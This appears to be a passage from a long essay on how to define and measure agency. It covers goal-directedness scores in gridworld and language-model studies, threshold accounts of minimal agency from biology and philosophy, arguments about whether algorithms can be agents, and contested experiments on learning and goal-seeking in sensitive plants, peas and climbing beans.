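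In MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, some rankings were steady and others were not. Each program starts in the top left corner of a 4 by 10 grid and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. The researchers scored each program twice, once using the goal they had set and once using a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour.

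In the first experiment, the programs made random moves with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The goal found by search gave much higher scores than the researchers' own goal. The program that made the fewest random moves scored 26.1 (in natural logarithms) with the former and 2.4 with the latter. But up to a probability of 0.7, both scores fell with every increase in randomness, so those programs ranked in the same order under either goal. Above 0.7, both scores were close to zero.

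In the second experiment, the programs always made the best moves, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score with the set goal | Score with the searched-for goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Here the two methods give opposite orders for three of the six pairs of programs. For one of these pairs, the programs with one-square and four-square goals, the difference between the scores from the search is within the margin of error that MacDermott and colleagues report. For the other two it is larger. They explain that a program with a larger goal still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behavior better than the one they set. The search is also imperfect. For the program with the one-square goal, it found no goal that predicted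 behavior as well as the set goal, although a complete search over a wide enough range of goals would have found one at least as good.

More recent studies of language models have to account for differences in ability and task difficulty. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows. A weak model could therefore rank above a stronger one that makes less use of its abilities. The frame includes the researchers' estimate of each model's abilities, and a score above 1 would show that the estimate was wrong.

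*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models chose the best move less often as grids became larger and had more obstacles. If researchers tested one model on a small open grid and another on a large crowded one, the ranking could reflect the grids more than the models.

### Disagreeing about a written frame

Two assessors who use the same data, options, variables and candidate goals should get the same MEG score, apart from errors in the search for a goal. If they use different frames and state them, they can at least see why their scores differ. If one reports 0.531 bits for the animal in the maze and the other reports 1.016, each can work out the other's figure from the animal's success rate and the other's list of options. The biologists who drew different boundaries around a tissue could not convert their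 verdicts this way.

The two lists also show that the assessors disagree only about whether staying at the fork was a real option. They can test that by putting food at the fork and seeing whether the animal stays. No similar experiment would settle whether a thermostat's designers belong inside its boundary.

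## Minimum conditions for agency

On MEG, a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly scores higher for goal-directedness than an animal that finds its food in 70 per cent of trials. Defenders of threshold accounts think a system must meet certain conditions before it has any agency to measure. On most of their accounts, the animal meets these conditions but the thermostat does not, however reliably it switches.

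### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Abel and colleagues adapted their conditions from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions from robotics and biology. They concluded that an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derived three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

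The first condition is individuality, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them for convenience. A cell, by contrast, makes its own membrane and the molecules inside it, and would fall apart if it stopped.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered defining this by who supplies the energy. But a gliding bird uses hardly any energy of its own, and gliding towards a target is still something it does. They then considered statistical measures of influence. These would struggle to tell a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, because gravity and air resistance dominate nearly all of both descents. They settled on a weaker requirement, that an agent sometimes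 changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment,

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. Q stands for all the conditions that govern how they affect each other, and p for some of those conditions. In the last equation, the system changes p during some interval T. Before the diver jumps, the rock holds her up. She replaces that condition with free fall by moving her muscles. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce only a hop.

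Normativity requires that a system's interaction with its environment can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium can fail to find food, and this affects whether it survives, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
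| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when she writes a letter, and the kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

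They also describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features, a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. To be an agent, such a system must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. Living things that do this are agents, but the definition does not require life and could also apply to a network of habits that sustain one another.

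### Parts that maintain one another

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a similar idea, closure of constraints, in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). A constraint channels a process, as a pipe channels water. In a system with closure, the constraints produce one another. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (Jaeger, 2024) illustrates this with a single cell, whose metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, and pumps in the membrane maintain that composition. The pumps are made of proteins that the metabolism produced. The cell still needs food from outside, because closure applies to the constraints and not to the supply of matter and energy.

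A candle flame comes close to this. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, and the burning vapour produces more heat. Each of these processes depends on another, so the flame arguably meets the network part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. But a candle-maker made the wick and shaped the wax, and the flame uses them up without replacing them. Jaeger distinguishes organisms from flames on this basis, because organisms use energy to build the constraints that keep them going.

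On Moreno and Mossio's account, an agent must have closure and also act on its environment in ways that maintain its organisation. Its own continued existence therefore gives it a standard of success that no designer or observer has to supply.

But living things also seem to follow standards other than survival. Fulda gives the example of neutrophils, white blood cells that chase and engulf bacteria to protect the body. A neutrophil that dies doing this has failed by the standard of its own survival but may have done its job for the body. Jaeger says that most cases of self-sacrifice make sense once biologists consider the benefit to relatives. That is plausible, but it makes natural selection a second source of norms, so the cell's organisation alone no longer determines what counts as success.

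### Whole organisms and learned control

In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that agency begins with a whole organism's functional, coordinated behaviour, when that behaviour comes from the organism's central capacities and not just from a subsystem. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs together, qualifies even though it has no perceptions or thoughts. Burge does not count a heartbeat as something the person does, whereas Okasha's minimal concept treats the heart itself as an agent.

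Fred Dretske's requirement is harder for simple creatures to meet. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he requires that an internal state gain its control over behaviour through the system's own learning, and because of what the state indicates. A traditional thermostat doesn't meet this requirement. It contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the boiler. The bend carries information about the temperature, but the strip controls the boiler because an engineer connected it that way.

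A rat could meet this requirement by learning to press a lever when a light is on. At first, a brain state registers the light but has no effect on the rat's paw. Pressing brings food only when the light is on, so the rat's brain gradually connects that state to the movement. The state now controls the paw because it indicates that the light is on. An inherited reflex could produce the same movement, but Dretske would not count it. Natural selection can explain why a species has the reflex, but the individual animal did not acquire it through experience.

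In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin says that many computer programs meet Dretske's criteria, including programs that learn from examples paired with correct answers, such as one that labels photographs. Butlin thinks the criteria admit too many programs and that only those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, should count as agents. A photograph labeller's answer does not affect which picture comes next, whereas a robot that turns left changes what its camera sees, and reinforcement learning can teach it to make use of such effects.

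### Four systems, four accounts

Suppose a robot has learned from rewards to find its charging point before its battery runs out. Engineers chose to reward charging, and technicians replace the robot's worn parts. The table compares this robot with a candle flame, an ordinary thermostat and a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

| Account | Flame | Thermostat | Bacterium | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
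| Barandiaran and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| Moreno and Mossio | no | no | yes | no |
| Burge | no | no | probably | doubtful |
| Dretske | no | no | no | yes |

The bacterium's verdict is the only one in the first row that appears in Barandiaran and colleagues' own table. The others follow from applying their conditions. The flame leans over in a draught but does nothing to protect itself. The thermostat's goals are what Fulda calls derivative, because they come from its designers and users. The robot has the same problem on this account. Barandiaran and colleagues reject as a model of agency any system that only satisfies norms from outside, but they allow that robots whose habits maintain themselves could qualify.

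Burge's entries are less certain. A bacterium swims as a coordinated whole, much as a paramecium does, and its swimming has a biological function. The robot's movements are also coordinated, but their function comes from the engineers, and it is unclear whether such a function can replace a biological one.

All four accounts exclude the flame and the thermostat, so each answers the simplest version of the overattribution objection. But none clearly includes both the bacterium and the robot. Barandiaran and colleagues find it "very difficult to conceive of" a system that meets their three conditions and is not an agent, but on Dretske's account the bacterium is such a system. The two accounts differ on whether agency depends on having something at stake or on having learned what to do.

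The bacterium's status as an agent is also less certain than it seems. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that its swimming depends on its metabolism. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that fits its sugar receptor but that it cannot digest. It fails by its own norm, which is consistent with having a norm. But if its swimming stays the same however badly nourished it is, the swimming looks like a reflex that works independently of the rest of the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to classify such mechanisms.

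### Jaeger's case against algorithmic agents

Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot be an agent, even if it controls a robot. Organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them the goal of staying alive without anyone assigning it. An algorithm's goals come from people, either directly or through training data. Jaeger also points out that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes help make the proteins that read and copy the genes.

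Finally, he argues that an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and the organism must work out which problems matter. An algorithm operates in a "small world" of variables and rules that somebody else has defined. It can find very complicated patterns there but cannot replace the framework it works in.

Jaeger thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, so more data and larger models do not bring an algorithm closer to agency. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at many tasks, so better performance alone would not refute him. He also accepts that a computer can simulate a self-producing system, although he thinks the simulation would leave something out.

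One reply is that a goal can belong to a system even if somebody else put it there. Suppose chemists assemble a cell from raw ingredients because they want it to make insulin. If it then feeds itself, repairs itself and avoids poisons, it meets all the conditions for closure, whatever the chemists' purpose. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, might still exclude it, because they include historicity among the characteristics of agents, meaning that organisms come from earlier organisms and have a history of their own. Read strictly, that requirement would also exclude the first cells on Earth but admit their offspring, even with exactly the same organisation.

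Jaeger's case therefore depends more on self-manufacture than on where goals come from, and some philosophers doubt that agency requires self-manufacture. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that artificial systems trained with rewards meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. It adds that some of these systems search ahead using a model of their environment, and may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

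Jaeger could reply that engineers chose the robot's rewards. But a newborn animal did not choose what it would find pleasant or painful either. He could then say that the animal's pleasures and pains help maintain its body, whereas the robot does not have to maintain itself. That is a real difference, but someone who follows Dretske or Butlin can accept it and deny that it matters for agency. Learning more about how the robot works would not settle this disagreement.

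Two of Jaeger's supporting arguments are weaker. He notes that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting its performance, and that an algorithm does not expend energy to persist. But laboratories also freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and a frozen bacterium does no work to persist. The contrast between organisms and algorithms holds only while they are active, because a thawed bacterium must maintain itself again, whereas technicians maintain a running program.

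Jaeger also says that no algorithm can solve the general problem of deciding what is relevant. To define the options it should search through, the algorithm would first have to know which features of the situation mattered, and finding that out would take another search. But his example of an organism that copes with this problem is a bacterium with evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. A short program could do this too, by making a robot keep going when one sensor is active and turn when another is. The bacterium inherited its solution and a designer can supply the robot's, so the example does not show that organisms can do something here that algorithms cannot.

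### Levin's hybrids

Levin would reject the line each of these accounts draws between agents and non-agents, because evolution is gradual and engineers can combine living and artificial parts. He asks which living things "really care" about anything. Fish might, and perhaps single cells might too. It is harder to say for mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from independent organisms.

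His hybrids range from a person whose brain drives assistive devices, whom he describes as 95 per cent human and 5 per cent robotic, to a robot with some human brain cells, which is 5 per cent human. Levin argues that engineers could build any proportion in between, and that no particular percentage could mark where true cognition begins. Researchers have already connected animal brains to robots, and neurons growing on a plate have learned to control a flight simulator.

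Percentages are a poor test of threshold accounts because these accounts concern how a system is organised, not how much of it is alive. Suppose that two robots are each 5 per cent living cells. A technician feeds the cells in one, while the cells in the other steer the robot and will starve unless it finds sugar. Only the second robot's cells depend on what the whole machine does. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions do not mention being alive. She argues that this kind of approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that some systems of people and machines are autonomous agents.

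Levin could put the same challenge in terms of organisation. Suppose the technician supplies 99 per cent of the sugar and the robot has to find the rest. The technician then supplies 98 per cent, then 97, until the robot has to find it all. The cells depend on the robot a little more at each step, and a new agent doesn't seem to appear at any particular one.

### Why borderline cases don't abolish the distinction

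This reasoning resembles an ancient puzzle about baldness. A man with 100,000 hairs is not bald, and losing a single hair never makes a man bald. Repeating this step 100,000 times leads to the plainly false conclusion that a man with no hair is not bald, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Two cases can therefore differ even when small steps connect them. Similarly, a series of hybrids between a robot and a person does not show that the robot is an agent, or that the person is not. Nor does it show that the robot must have a little agency, since baldness also has degrees and the man with 100,000 hairs is not slightly bald.

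Borderline cases cause much more trouble for someone who insists on a sharp threshold. Anyone who says that a man becomes bald when he has fewer than 10,000 hairs has to explain why losing that one hair makes the difference. A country can set its voting age at eighteen because elections need a rule, even though several nearby ages would have worked as well. Defenders of a threshold for agency can't choose their line this way if they claim to have discovered what a genuine agent is. Some philosophers think that an exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else but that nobody can know what it is. Someone could say the same about agency, but a line that nobody can find would not help engineers classify their hybrids.

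A better defense of sharp thresholds is that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. Water cools steadily and then freezes. Self-maintenance might work similarly. Suppose a system loses a tenth of its remaining parts every day and, without help, rebuilds a fixed share of each day's losses.

| Share of losses rebuilt | Parts left after 10 days | Parts left after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
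| 99% | 99% | 37% |
| 90% | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | practically none |
| None | 35% | practically none |

After ten days, there is no obvious place to draw a line between the systems. After 1,000 days, the system that rebuilds everything is intact, while one that rebuilds 90 per cent has almost disappeared. A lineage of primitive cells could go from nearly complete to complete self-repair in a single generation, so gradual evolution does not rule out a sharp threshold of this kind.

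But the parent and its offspring would behave almost identically on any given day, so it is strange to say that only the offspring was an agent. Requiring complete self-repair is also too strict, since animals age and die. A mouse maintains itself well for a month but not for a century, so a defender of the threshold has to say how long a system must maintain itself, and different answers will count different systems as agents.

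Threshold accounts keep most of their appeal even if their borders are vague. A healthy bacterium can clearly be an agent and a thermostat clearly not, with primitive cells and some hybrids as borderline cases. Barandiaran and colleagues already accept that normativity can be stronger or weaker. They could accept a vague border without committing themselves to a continuum with no lower limit, but they would have to give up the idea that every system either is or is not an agent.

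Even if some cases of agency are vague, others that look intermediate can have clear answers. Soto and Sonnenschein exclude viruses, even though they get copied as if they were preserving themselves. They argue that a virus relies on the cell it infects and has no organisation of its own that could produce active behaviour. They also exclude ecosystems, even though these contain many agents and are more complex than any of them.

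### Conditions for entry, degrees above

On a mixed view, a system must meet certain conditions to be an agent at all, and agents then differ in how much agency they have. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to this view. They call their definition one of minimal agency and suggest that more complex agents deal with space and time in richer ways. The bacterium *E. coli* registers only the rise and fall of a chemical's concentration and has no sense of its own position. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by matching what they see to a remembered series of views. Some birds and mammals also use distances, and humans can represent space and time with symbols.

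Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, again treats agency as a form of organised autonomy, in systems ranging from primitive cells to people. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, also combines conditions with degrees. He sets out eight criteria for a system that causes its own actions, but says that our ordinary concept of agency is graded. A person who steals bread because it is the only way to feed their family has less control over the situation than one who steals it for fun. Both are agents, so this example fits a scale that applies only to systems that meet the criteria.

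If a mixed view requires closure for agency, the thermostat has no agency despite its MEG score of 1 bit, while the animal in the maze keeps its score of 0.119. The score still measures how well a goal predicts each system's choices, but it measures agency only in systems that meet the conditions.

This answers much of the charge that continuum accounts attribute agency too widely. Lightning and lecterns do not become agents when somebody finds a useful way of attributing goals to them. But if closure is the minimum condition for agency, every yeast cell that acts to maintain itself is an agent, and so perhaps are many of the cells in a human body. DiFrisco and Gawne, who deny that agency explains anything in yeast, would still think this counts far too many things as agents. Dretske's condition would rule out yeast, though it would count photograph labellers as agents.

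Fulda raises a different problem for closure. Describing how a cell's constraints maintain one another seems to explain its behaviour without mentioning goals, which makes agency redundant. Fulda suggests starting with behaviour. A cheetah turns whenever the gazelle it is chasing turns, and an amoeba pursues its prey in a similar way by very different means. Goals are not redundant here, because biologists can use them to explain what the two chases have in common, and then use closure to explain how each organism is physically capable of its chase. But the thermostat also reaches its target despite disturbances, so behaviour alone can't exclude it. Fulda excludes it because its goals are derivative, and closure could help to justify this by showing how goals can come from a system's own organisation.

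Conditions based on organisation are less vulnerable to the charge of observer-dependence. Neither buying a neural device for pigeons nor planning a kidnapping changes how the cells of the pigeon or the captive maintain one another. The pigeon and the captive therefore remain agents whatever tools or purposes other people have. The frame still matters, as Abel and colleagues argue. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose what to treat as a condition of the interaction, p in their equations, and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

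But meeting these conditions only puts the captive in the same category as a bacterium. Much of what the kidnapper ignores, such as the captive's ability to follow an argument, concerns his degree of agency above the threshold. If the most efficient method of control determines that degree, the locked door still lowers the captive's agency. The mixed view avoids this only if it measures degrees by something the captive can do, such as how far ahead he can plan.

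A threshold also creates a problem for capable systems near it. Suppose that a hybrid robot scores 0.9 bits for pursuing its goals and rebuilds 99 per cent of the parts it loses. If the threshold requires 100 per cent, a small improvement raises the robot's agency from zero to 0.9 bits while its behaviour hardly changes. A defender of the threshold could avoid this jump by multiplying the score by the share of losses the robot rebuilds, so that its agency would rise only from 0.891 to 0.9 bits. But then a robot that rebuilt only 1 per cent of its losses would also have a little agency, and the threshold would have become another continuum. If the defender instead keeps the threshold but makes its border vague, they have to accept that there may be no fact about whether some very capable hybrids are agents.

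## Experiments on learning and goal-seeking in plants

A plant builds and repairs its own parts, so it fits accounts of agency based on self-maintenance much better than a thermostat does. But it could maintain itself with fixed reflexes alone. Some researchers have reported that plants also remember, learn and pursue goals, and each claim needs different evidence. A plant has memory if a past event still affects its behaviour, and it learns if experience changes how it responds to something. To show that it pursues a goal, an experimenter has to find that it reaches the same result in a different way when its usual response no longer works.

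### Sensitive plants that stop folding their leaves

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves within seconds when something disturbs it, probably as a defence against plant-eating animals. Photosynthesis drops by up to 40 per cent while the leaves are closed, so the plant would benefit from habituation, the gradual loss of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Biologists often count habituation as the simplest form of learning.

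Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, trained 56 potted plants, half in dim light and half in brighter light. In one day, they gave each plant seven sets of 60 consecutive drops, letting the pot slide down a rail and fall 15 centimetres onto foam. After each set they measured how far three of the plant's leaves had reopened. The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing at all. Plants in dim light reopened their leaves further. Another 16 plants received one drop in the morning and one eight hours later, and did not habituate. The same person measured each plant before and after a set, and Gagliano and colleagues do not mention blinding.

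A plant too tired to move its leaves would also stop folding them. To check for fatigue, the researchers put each plant on a shaker for five seconds after its sixth set of drops. The leaves folded again, so the plants could still move them. In *Learning in Plants* (2016), Abramson and Chicas-Mosier describe a similar, much earlier result in which leaflets that had stopped closing for drops of water still closed at the touch of a finger.

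In a 2017 commentary, Biegler argued that the evidence for habituation was insufficient. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, took his main concern to be exhaustion, and replied that exhausted plants could not have folded their leaves when shaken. That rules out complete exhaustion, but partly exhausted leaves might still respond to a strong stimulus. At 250 revolutions per minute, the shaker turned about 21 times in five seconds, whereas each drop was a single jolt. Shaking and dropping closed the leaves of fresh plants equally well, but the two may still differ in strength, because either might be more than enough to close a fresh leaf.

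Reversing the order would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could shake some plants until they stopped folding their leaves and then drop them. If the plants had learned to ignore shaking in particular, they should fold their leaves when dropped. If their leaves were tired and only a stronger stimulus could move them, the drop should have no effect, because it is weaker than the shaking.

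The shaker test also leaves open whether the plants still sensed the drops. In their reply to Biegler, Gagliano and colleagues write that the plants responded to the drop again after the shaking, so they must have sensed it. But in the 2014 results, the leaves were as open after those later drops as they had been before the shaking. A leaf could stay open because the plant ignores the drop or because its sensors have temporarily stopped reacting to it.

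### What the sensitive plants remembered

Temporary loss of sensitivity is a less likely explanation if the effect lasts for days. Six days after training, the plants in dim light reopened their leaves as far as they had at the end of the training day, while the response of those in brighter light had declined by 23 per cent. But the researchers measured the leaves only after another 60 drops, so, as Gagliano and colleagues acknowledge, a plant could have forgotten everything and habituated again during the test. They also noticed that some plants did not fully close their leaves on the sixth day, and that others reopened them after two or three drops instead of four to six. This is better evidence of memory, though the observation was informal.

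The researchers then moved plants from dim to brighter light, or the reverse, and tested them again after 28 days. The well-known claim that a sensitive plant can remember for a month comes from this test. The plants moved out of dim light opened their leaves about as far as they had at the end of their original training. But that was also not significantly different from how far they had opened them in their first set of drops, when they had nothing to remember. The plants moved into dim light opened their leaves further than before, but untrained plants in dim light had also opened theirs further than untrained plants in brighter light.

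Gagliano and colleagues argue that the plants' stronger and more uniform responses during retraining rule out rapid rehabituation. Those changes might also come from the plants being a month older. The control plants at the retest received only one drop. The experiment needed a group of untrained plants of the same age that received their first 60 drops that day, with their leaves measured after every few drops. If the trained plants habituated faster than such a group, that would show memory lasting a month.

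The experiment gives less support to the claim that the plants were pursuing a goal. Gagliano and colleagues proposed that the plants balance the danger of being eaten against the need for light. They therefore expected plants moved into brighter light to become more cautious, but the plants did not. The researchers then suggested that keeping the leaves open was especially useful in the new conditions because it maximized the light the plants gathered. If caution and boldness would both have counted as good foraging, we can't tell from the outcome whether the plants were pursuing that goal. A simpler explanation is that dim light makes leaves reopen more readily and that this effect can persist.

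An experimenter could test for a goal by using stimuli that folding might protect the plant against. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) starts from the idea that if folding is a defence against herbivores, the plants should not habituate to harmful stimuli. But a reflex triggered by the damage itself could also pass that test. A stricter version would give two groups the same drops and the same small cuts, with a drop reliably coming just before a cut in only one group. If only that group kept folding in response to the drops, the plants would have learned to treat a drop as a warning. The result would favour a goal only if the plants also protected themselves in some other way when folding did not work.

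### Peas and the fan

In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) tested whether pea seedlings can learn by association, as dogs do when they learn to salivate at a bell. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes, and a blue light came on for an hour, starting 30 minutes before the fan stopped. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for the others always in the opposite arm. The researchers varied which arm had the light.

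On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them received the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the rule would grow away from the side where it had last received light. All 19 trained seedlings that received neither fan nor light grew towards the side last lit. With the fan, 8 of 13 seedlings in one group and 9 of 13 in the other grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings trained during their normal daytime grew into the predicted arm, while all 10 controls again grew towards the side last lit.

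The design addresses several simpler explanations. If the seedlings simply grew towards moving air, both groups would have grown towards the fan, but most of the second group grew away from it. In a pilot with 30 seedlings and a light in each arm, the fan made no significant difference. The predicted arm was always on the right in the first experiment, but the second experiment balanced left and right. The scoring was partly blind, with one person judging which way each seedling had grown and a colleague who had set up the test recording the answer.

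The best rival explanation to learning is that the fan disrupted growth towards the light. Seedlings without a fan would then grow towards the last light, while those with a fan would grow either way at random. The researchers' statistical tests compared these two sets of seedlings, so they show that the fan affected growth but not that the seedlings had learned from it. Altogether, 28 of the 44 seedlings with a fan followed the rule. Tossing 44 coins gives 28 or more heads about one time in twenty. Recording the 44 choices takes 44 bits if growth is random and about 41.6 bits if 64 per cent of seedlings follow the rule. The learning model saves only 2.4 bits, which is less than it would take to state the model.

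One result counts against the idea that the fan simply disrupts growth. When the researchers trained and tested 15 seedlings during their usual night, 12 grew towards the arm where the light had last appeared, even though the fan was blowing in the other arm. Random growth would rarely be so one-sided. The disruption explanation therefore has to assume that the fan disrupts growth only by day, and the learning explanation has to make a similar assumption, that peas learn only by day.

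Testing each trained group with the fan in both positions would help decide between the models. Suppose the last light was on the left and the fan is now on the right. Seedlings that had learned to expect light beside the fan should grow right, and those that had learned to expect it opposite the fan should grow left. If the fan only disrupts growth, the same proportion of each group should grow into each arm. Gagliano and colleagues tested each group with the fan in only one position relative to the last light.

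If the result is sound, the seedlings learned and remembered. But they might have learned only a habit of growing towards or away from moving air, without pursuing light. To test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or to get food, psychologists feed the rat first and see whether it still presses. An experimenter could similarly give some trained seedlings plenty of light before the test. If those seedlings then ignored the fan but still bent towards a real light, it would be harder to call their response to the fan a fixed habit.

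### Markel's failure to replicate the result

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more seedlings and stricter blinding. He put the finished plants in random order, and an independent observer scored them while Markel was in another room.

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of pea | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |
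| Trained seedlings tested with the fan | 44 | 103 |
| Trained seedlings tested without it | 29 | 100 |
| Growth without the fan | always towards the last light | only slightly more often towards it |
| Significant effect of the fan | yes | no |

The first column leaves out seedlings that Gagliano and colleagues trained partly or wholly outside their normal daytime. Markel lost about 40 per cent of his plants because they reached the fork too early or too late. He also added controls that were trained with a moving light but no fan. Some then received a fan on one side or the other, while others received none. These controls could have tested the disruption model directly, but the 27 plants that never received a fan grew almost at random, so there was little growth towards the last light for a fan to disrupt.

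Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that this made the replication unsuitable as a test of learning, because associative training depends on a stimulus that already produces the response, as food does for the dogs. In their own second experiment, seedlings that did not reliably grow towards the light had not shown learning either. Gagliano's group suspected that Markel's mazes stood so close together in a small cabinet that light leaked between them. The group's own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

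In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel accepted that the weak response to light had made learning harder to detect, but he thought the perfect response in the original study was the surprising result. Most experiments on growth towards light use at least three hours of light from one side, whereas these seedlings had received one hour, after earlier sessions from both sides. Thale cress (*Arabidopsis*) has barely begun to bend after an hour. The light in the maze also came mostly from above, and pea shoots move in circles as they grow, which should make their direction many hours later harder to predict. Markel compared images of the two set-ups and concluded that the cameras accounted for most of the apparent difference in brightness, though he agreed that his closer spacing had let in more background light.

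Neither side's argument explains why the control plants behaved so differently. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if each of the 29 original control seedlings had a 90 per cent chance of growing towards the last light, all 29 would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. The variety of pea, the lamps or some detail of the procedure may have mattered. Until a laboratory can reliably get untrained or undisturbed peas to follow the last light, another failure to find learning will be open to the same objection.

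Other researchers have found the experiment hard to repeat. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* reports 11 problems that the lab's researchers and their colleagues had when they tried, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. In August 2026, FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, still listed only Markel's attempt. According to *Debunking a myth*, Adelman reviewed older studies of associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s, and found that the results were mixed and that no one had replicated the positive ones.

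### Beans beside a pole

A climbing bean looks more like an agent with a goal. As its shoot grows, the tip swings in wide loops, a movement called circumnutation, and when the shoot meets a pole, it winds around it. Raja, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *The dynamics of plant nutation*, compared the movements of bean shoots with and without a pole to climb. The pole was 90 centimetres tall; Raja, Silva and colleagues (2021) corrected the original figure of 0.90 centimetres in *Author Correction*.

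They analysed how regular, predictable and complex the shoots' movements were, because researchers have found characteristic patterns of this kind in movements that people and animals control adaptively. Their results support the hypothesis that a nearby pole influences how the shoots move. That would be evidence that beans can detect a pole before climbing it, which requires neither memory nor learning. The claim that beans detect the pole is weaker than the claim that they aim for it. A magnet also influences the path and regularity of a steel pendulum swinging near it, although the pendulum isn't trying to reach anything.

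The rival model uses growth to explain how the shoot moves. *Autonomously shaping natural climbing plants*, a study that used beans to cover an engineered frame, attributes the looping movement to unequal growth on different sides of the shoot, caused by reversible changes in the water content of its cells. Gravity, pressure and touch can alter the movement, and beans also grow strongly towards blue light. A pole might therefore affect a shoot by changing the light around it. Once the shoot touches the pole, unequal growth could wind the shoot around it without any further guidance.

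A shoot that swings in a full circle will hit many nearby poles by chance. To measure steering, an experimenter could film beans without a pole and record how soon and how often their tips pass through the place where the pole would have been. If beans with a pole get there sooner or more often, chance alone does not explain the difference. Repeating the test with a narrow strip of shade instead of a pole would show whether a change in the light has the same effect.

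Even a successful shade test would not rule out a goal, because animals also find things by following cues. A detour would be a more informative test, as in the maze with the mesh screen. The experimenter could put a clear sheet between the bean and the pole, with a gap at one side, and give other beans the same sheet and gap but no pole. If the bean only bends towards a cue from the pole, it should keep pressing against the sheet. If a goal model is better, more beans should go through the gap when there is a pole than when there isn't. The second group is needed because a circling shoot will sometimes find the gap by chance. The test only works if the sheet lets the relevant cue through.

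The movement of tendrils is another possible sign of goal-seeking. *Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants* describes experiments by Guerra and colleagues in which pea plants changed the direction of their circling to approach a support. The speed of the tendrils and the distance between their tips depended on whether the support was thick or thin. Darwin had seen tendrils of another climber, *Bignonia capreolata*, seize sticks that were too thick and then let go. *Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants* treats his observation as some support for the speculative idea that climbing plants can judge thickness.

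The peas' adjustment before contact is the more interesting result, because a tendril that lets go might simply loosen whenever it fails to coil tightly. But the peas might be responding to light, since a thick support blocks more of it than a thin one. An experimenter could test this by putting a thin support in front of a broad dark strip. If the tendrils opened as widely as they do for a thick support, their opening would depend on light rather than thickness. If they opened wide at first but less widely on later attempts at the same support, that would also be evidence of learning.

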